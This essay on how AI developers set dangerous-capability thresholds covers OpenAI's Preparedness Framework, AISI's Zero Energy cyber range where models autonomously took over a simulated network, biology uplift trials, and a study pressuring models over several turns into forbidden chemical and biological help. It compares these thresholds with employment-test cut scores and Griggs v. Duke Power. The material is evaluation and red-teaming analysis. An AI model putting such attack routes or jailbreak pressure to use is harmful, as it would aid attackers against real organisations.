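Several AI companies have written down in advance which findings about dangerous capabilities will lead them to restrict a model. Employers who test applicants make a similar choice when they set a pass mark. Both have to decide how much evidence is enough and who has to supply it.

### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to certain safeguards once a model becomes capable enough. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans a release. This makes sense because a model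 can do damage inside the company, or be stolen, before any customer uses it.

To set a threshold, OpenAI starts from a harm, such as attackers breaking into the computers that run a power grid, and asks what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. It rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish. Evaluators test the model on tasks similar to these. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends safeguards.

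The threshold in this chain is described in words, so no particular score marks the Critical level. People have to judge whether a set of results fits the description, which can be vague. The commentator ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, could not tell whether High capability in biology meant enabling 0.01% of novices to create a biological threat or enabling all of them, and testing a model can't settle which one OpenAI meant. The commentator also objected that the High level for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might greatly help human attackers well before it could work alone.

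OpenAI first applied the Critical level to a model called Astra. In August 2026 it announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out Critical capability, and it changed several of its safety practices. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, but the company still used the Critical level when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

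"Cannot rule out" and "meets" are different claims. The first means that the developer lacks evidence that the model is unable to do something. OpenAI treated that lack of evidence as a reason to act, as Anthropic had in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

### How much failed attempts can show

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model fails at all 20 of its attempts to break into a system. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

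p = 1 − .05^(1/20) = .139

So a model that succeeds about 14% of the time could easily have produced this result. This table gives the same bound for larger tests, and what an attacker with 100 more attempts could expect if the true rate were that high:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
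| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A 1% success rate is low for most purposes, but an attacker who can try 100 times and needs only one success has a 63% chance of getting it (1 − .99¹⁰⁰). To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts with no successes. Testing self-driving cars poses the same problem, because severe crashes are rare.

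The table's figures also hold only if the attempts are independent. If all 3,000 failed because the model lacked one tool, they show little more than a single failure would.

A cheaper approach is to test something easier. If a model with good tools can't break into badly protected systems, it presumably can't break into well-protected ones either, and the evaluator can stop there. But this relies on people's sense of what is easy. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on real software and hardware, with challenges graded from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

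| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the Easy challenges than on the Hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. These results may be luck, but they are a reason to doubt that failing the Easy challenges would rule out success on harder ones. How much the two zeros for Elite show also depends on the number of challenges and attempts. They don't rule out the Critical level, because a model can reach it by meeting either of OpenAI's two descriptions, and only one requires attacks on many different systems.

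### The Zero Energy cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which would take people about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for an attacker to find.

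In December the institute published results from a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger protection and no planted route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate sections for offices, system administrators and researchers. A model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's accounts. It had to take control of the Windows machines in the research section by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the model this goal and no other guidance.

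| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behavior is good evidence that the models were not repeating a published solution. Repeating one would also have been difficult because the range was new and had no intended solution.

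Twelve successes out of twelve put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78% (.05^(1/12)). But this bound applies only to further runs on Zero Energy, the only network in the sample. If Zero Energy had a single weakness that this kind of model is good at finding, the model would succeed on every run there but might fail on the next network. AISI would learn more about defended networks in general from one run on each of twelve networks than from twelve runs on the same one, though building twelve would be far more expensive.

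The conditions also differed from a real attack, mostly in the model's favour. The facts in this table come from Zorz and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026):

| Condition | Probable effect on the model's chances |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards | Higher than for a member of the public |
| Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to intrusions | Higher |
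| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation | Higher |
| The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Higher than against an up-to-date company |
| An error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network | Higher than AISI intended |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
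| The models had no internet access and no human help | Probably lower |

AISI had meant the models to begin by breaking into the machines exposed to the outside world, but the router error let them reach protected services without doing so. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold than that they can get one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

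Nobody was watching the network, so the test doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed the attack during the fifteen hours it typically took. The goal was also narrow, since a thief who reached it would still have to find the valuable files, copy them and get away. AISI could find out how much a security team matters by having one defend the range in half of the runs.

Because of these limits, it would be wrong to predict that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over any given company. The result still matters because many real companies have weaker protection than Zero Energy, install updates late, and have nobody monitoring their systems at night. The comparison between models is cleaner than the comparison with April, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was tested on the same range under the same conditions and failed. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more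 time or different prompting.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the part of its definition that describes a new attack on a well-protected target, starting from a general goal. But a network with a faulty router and a missing Windows protection arguably isn't well protected. More runs wouldn't resolve this dispute, because it is about what OpenAI's threshold means.

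Real attacks could provide a check on such tests, but so far they have involved other models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen this rise since September. The attackers mostly used cheap open models or bought access to better ones from illegal resellers, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI already helps attackers with familiar methods, but these attacks can't show whether Astra would be as inventive against a company with a good security team as it was on the range.

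Once a model has reached a threshold, the important question is whether its safeguards work. Saying that they do is another inability claim, this time about the attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if an attacker made 20 such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one got through. The real figure may well be lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and can stop someone who keeps trying. To measure it, testers have to attack the whole system repeatedly, as a determined customer would.

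### Trials of help with laboratory work

A cyber range tests what a model does by itself. In biology, the main worry has been that a model could help a person who lacks the skills. Evaluators can test this with a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for hazardous work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The main outcome was whether a person completed the core set of tasks. About four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When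 the tasks were pooled, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate to about 22%. The pooled range also includes more than a doubling. But the trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

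When Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested novices on biological problems at a computer, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two trials had different participants, problems and models, so they can't show exactly how much of AI's benefit at a computer is lost in the laboratory. But a developer who had only the result from the computer-based trial would probably have overestimated how much AI helps with practical work. Both trials used models now well over a year old, and neither supports an inability claim about current ones.

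*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such studies. It bases them on five principles, four of which concern validity: whether the outcome measures the intended skill, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result holds for other people and settings, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is openness, so that others can check the work.

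Some of the problems the guidelines cover rarely arise in a drug trial. People in the comparison group may use an AI system of their own without saying so, which makes the AI being tested look less helpful than it is. The developer may update the model partway through, so that early and late participants receive different treatments. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and monitoring which AI systems each participant uses. They also warn that "uplift", the common name for the help that AI gives, has several meanings. Some organisations use it for any improvement in human performance, and others use it only for help with causing harm. OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model.

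The guidelines recommend a significance level of .005 for new causal claims, ten times as strict as the usual .05, which suits dangerous-capability evaluations badly. The stricter level reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't real, a sensible priority when studying whether AI helps pupils to write. But when studying whether AI helps people with dangerous work, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, and a stricter level makes it more likely. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, with a p-value of .059. That result meets neither standard, but a cautious developer would still want to know about it. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of each effect with its margin of error, which is more useful for a safety decision than labelling the result "significant" or "not significant".

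### Why knowledge, refusal and harm don't add up

To be useful to someone who wants to misuse it, a model must have dangerous knowledge, comply with the request, and give a practically useful answer. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three for twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics. The paper estimated knowledge by applying item response theory to the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. To measure what the paper calls defence, another AI system pressured the model over several turns to comply, and a grader scored how well it resisted. For harm, the paper recorded how often the model ultimately did not help and, when it did help, how useful its answer was in practice.

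These measurements can't be meaningfully added because they have different units. An ability estimate has an arbitrary zero, the defence score is a sum of points on a grading scheme, and the refusal rate is a proportion. Any total would depend on how the researchers happened to scale each part, as Münsterberg's tram-driver score depended on multiplying omissions by ten. The three also varied fairly independently, with correlations between .33 and .56 across the twelve models. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models gave answers just as useful as the others' when they did comply.

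Multiplying the parts of a score can make more sense than adding them. Suppose model A helps with 10% of harmful requests, and its answers score 80 out of 100 for practical usefulness. Model B helps with 80%, but its answers score only 10. The average harm per request is 8 for both (.10 × 80 and .80 × 10). But someone who makes fifty requests of model A will almost certainly get a very useful answer, while fifty requests of model B will produce about forty nearly useless ones. The average may be a fair summary for an occasional user, but it hides the difference that matters most for a persistent attacker. Jin and colleagues therefore report the parts as a profile and compare models one part at a time.

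The profile also shows a trend that a single score could hide. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but defence improved in only some. The answers that got past the defences did not become less useful.

A language model graded the answers for defence and harm, and three human experts checked a sample. It ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were higher than theirs by 24 points for defence and 18 points for harm, on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models. A regulator who wrote "no model may score above 50" into a rule would repeat the mistake the American armed forces made in 1976, when test scores ranked recruits reliably but were too high for the pass mark.

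### Cut scores and the two kinds of error

Makers of licensing exams usually ask experts to set the cut score. In the widely used Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971, each expert imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to practise. The expert then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for a 20-question exam average .65, the cut score is 13.

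Experts often disagree about these chances, and different methods can give different cut scores for the same exam. Exam boards reduce the disagreement by showing the experts how real candidates did and letting them revise their estimates. An AI developer can't do quite the same, because nobody had seen a model that was only just at the Critical level when OpenAI defined it, whereas nursing examiners have met many barely competent nurses.

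The best cut score also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. An employer can hire someone who is bad at the job or reject someone who would have been good at it, and raising the cut score makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The Army Air Forces were willing to reject people who would have succeeded because failed trainees were so expensive. A factory that is short of packers might hire nearly everyone and dismiss those who are too slow.

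For a dangerous capability, the developer can restrict a model that was harmless or release one that wasn't. Let C be the cost of needless safeguards, L the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed, and p the probability, given the test results, that they are needed. Adding them is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards once the probability passes 1%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold is about 2%. Nobody knows the loss or the cost accurately, and people who estimate them differently will want different thresholds. The formula also shows why being 90% sure that a model lacks a dangerous capability may be a poor reason to release it without safeguards.

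### *Griggs v. Duke Power* and the 1978 guidelines

Employers in the United States once had little need to justify their cut scores. At Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, Black employees could work only in the labour department, where every job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, the company introduced a short test of general intelligence and a test of mechanical comprehension for new employees who wanted to work in the better-paid departments. They also needed a high school diploma. The cut scores were about the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out roughly half of all graduates.

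The company had never studied whether the tests or the diploma had any relation to the work. White employees hired before the rules, who met neither requirement, continued to do their jobs satisfactorily. In one case, 58% of white candidates but only 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two the company used.

In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The employees didn't have to prove that Duke Power meant to discriminate. Once they showed that the requirements excluded far more Black applicants, the company had to show that the requirements were related to the job.

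In 1978 four federal agencies turned this into a working rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If one group's selection rate was less than four fifths of the most successful group's, the agencies generally treated the difference as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 50% of white applicants pass a test and 30% of Black applicants do, the ratio is .60, which is below the .80 threshold. The employer then had to show evidence that the test was valid or change its procedure. Under the guidelines, cut scores were also supposed to be reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of proficiency in the workforce. Duke Power's pass marks would have had difficulty meeting that standard. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but by then the guidelines had shaped employment testing for over four decades.

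AI systems that rank applicants raise the same issue. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on AI recruitment, and none established that a system could safely make the final decision on its own. That doesn't prove such systems are unsafe, but under the reasoning in *Griggs*, an employer whose system excludes one group at a much higher rate than others can't defend it by saying that nobody has proved it unsafe.

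### Who should have to prove what

The *Griggs* ruling divides the burden of proof into two stages. Someone must first show that a test has a harmful effect, and then the employer, who chose the test and has the records, must justify it. The employer doesn't have to validate every test in advance. A dangerous-capability threshold can work in a similar way. Once there is a credible sign that a model may have the capability, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August roughly followed this pattern. One difference is that the employees in *Griggs* could point to people whom Duke Power had already excluded, while an AI rule is supposed to take effect before anyone gets hurt.

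The case for putting the burden on the developer is strongest when the harm would be severe and hard to undo, since even a small probability can then justify safeguards. The developer also has the model, the test records and the income from sales, while the people an attack might harm have none of these. Waiting for proof is risky too when capabilities change quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it on their first attempt. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

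On the other hand, requiring proof that a model is harmless would amount to a ban, because nobody can provide it. Even weaker evidence is expensive. At $168 a run, 3,000 attempts on Zero Energy would cost about half a million dollars, and if they all failed, they would show only that the success rate on one network is probably below 0.1%. Safeguards can also hurt legitimate users. A hospital technician trying to find a flaw before criminals do needs much the same help as the criminals, and may be refused. OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, which helps large security firms more than the hospital. And restricting the best models doesn't stop attackers from using cheap open ones against companies that have neglected basic security.

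Competition is a further objection to acting alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on the news site ai-today.org, summarises OpenAI's argument that a company which holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants all leading developers to accept a series of limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a cautious company loses its customers to a careless one, its caution may not reduce the risk by much.

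These objections are mostly about how much proof to demand and for which decision. A company can reverse account monitoring and user vetting within weeks if further tests are reassuring, so "we cannot rule it out" seems a sufficient reason for them. Permanently stopping work on a model is a far bigger step and needs better evidence. Duke Power, likewise, had to produce some evidence that its tests were related to the work, and it had none. It did not have to prove that every applicant it rejected would have failed.

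Moving the burden of proof to the developer doesn't remove the temptation to test badly. Whether outsiders have to prove danger or the developer has to prove safety, the developer gains from weak tests, because a model that fails the test's tasks looks safe. The remedy is to use testers who don't profit from a low score, and to agree on the test before anyone sees the results. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for systems already in use, which states the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. A contract for a cyber threshold could name the kind of network, the defenders, the number of attempts, the help the model gets, and the result that would delay a release. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is not yet that specific. It suggests that the first check should be how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open the exact threshold and what a developer would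 have to do to pass.
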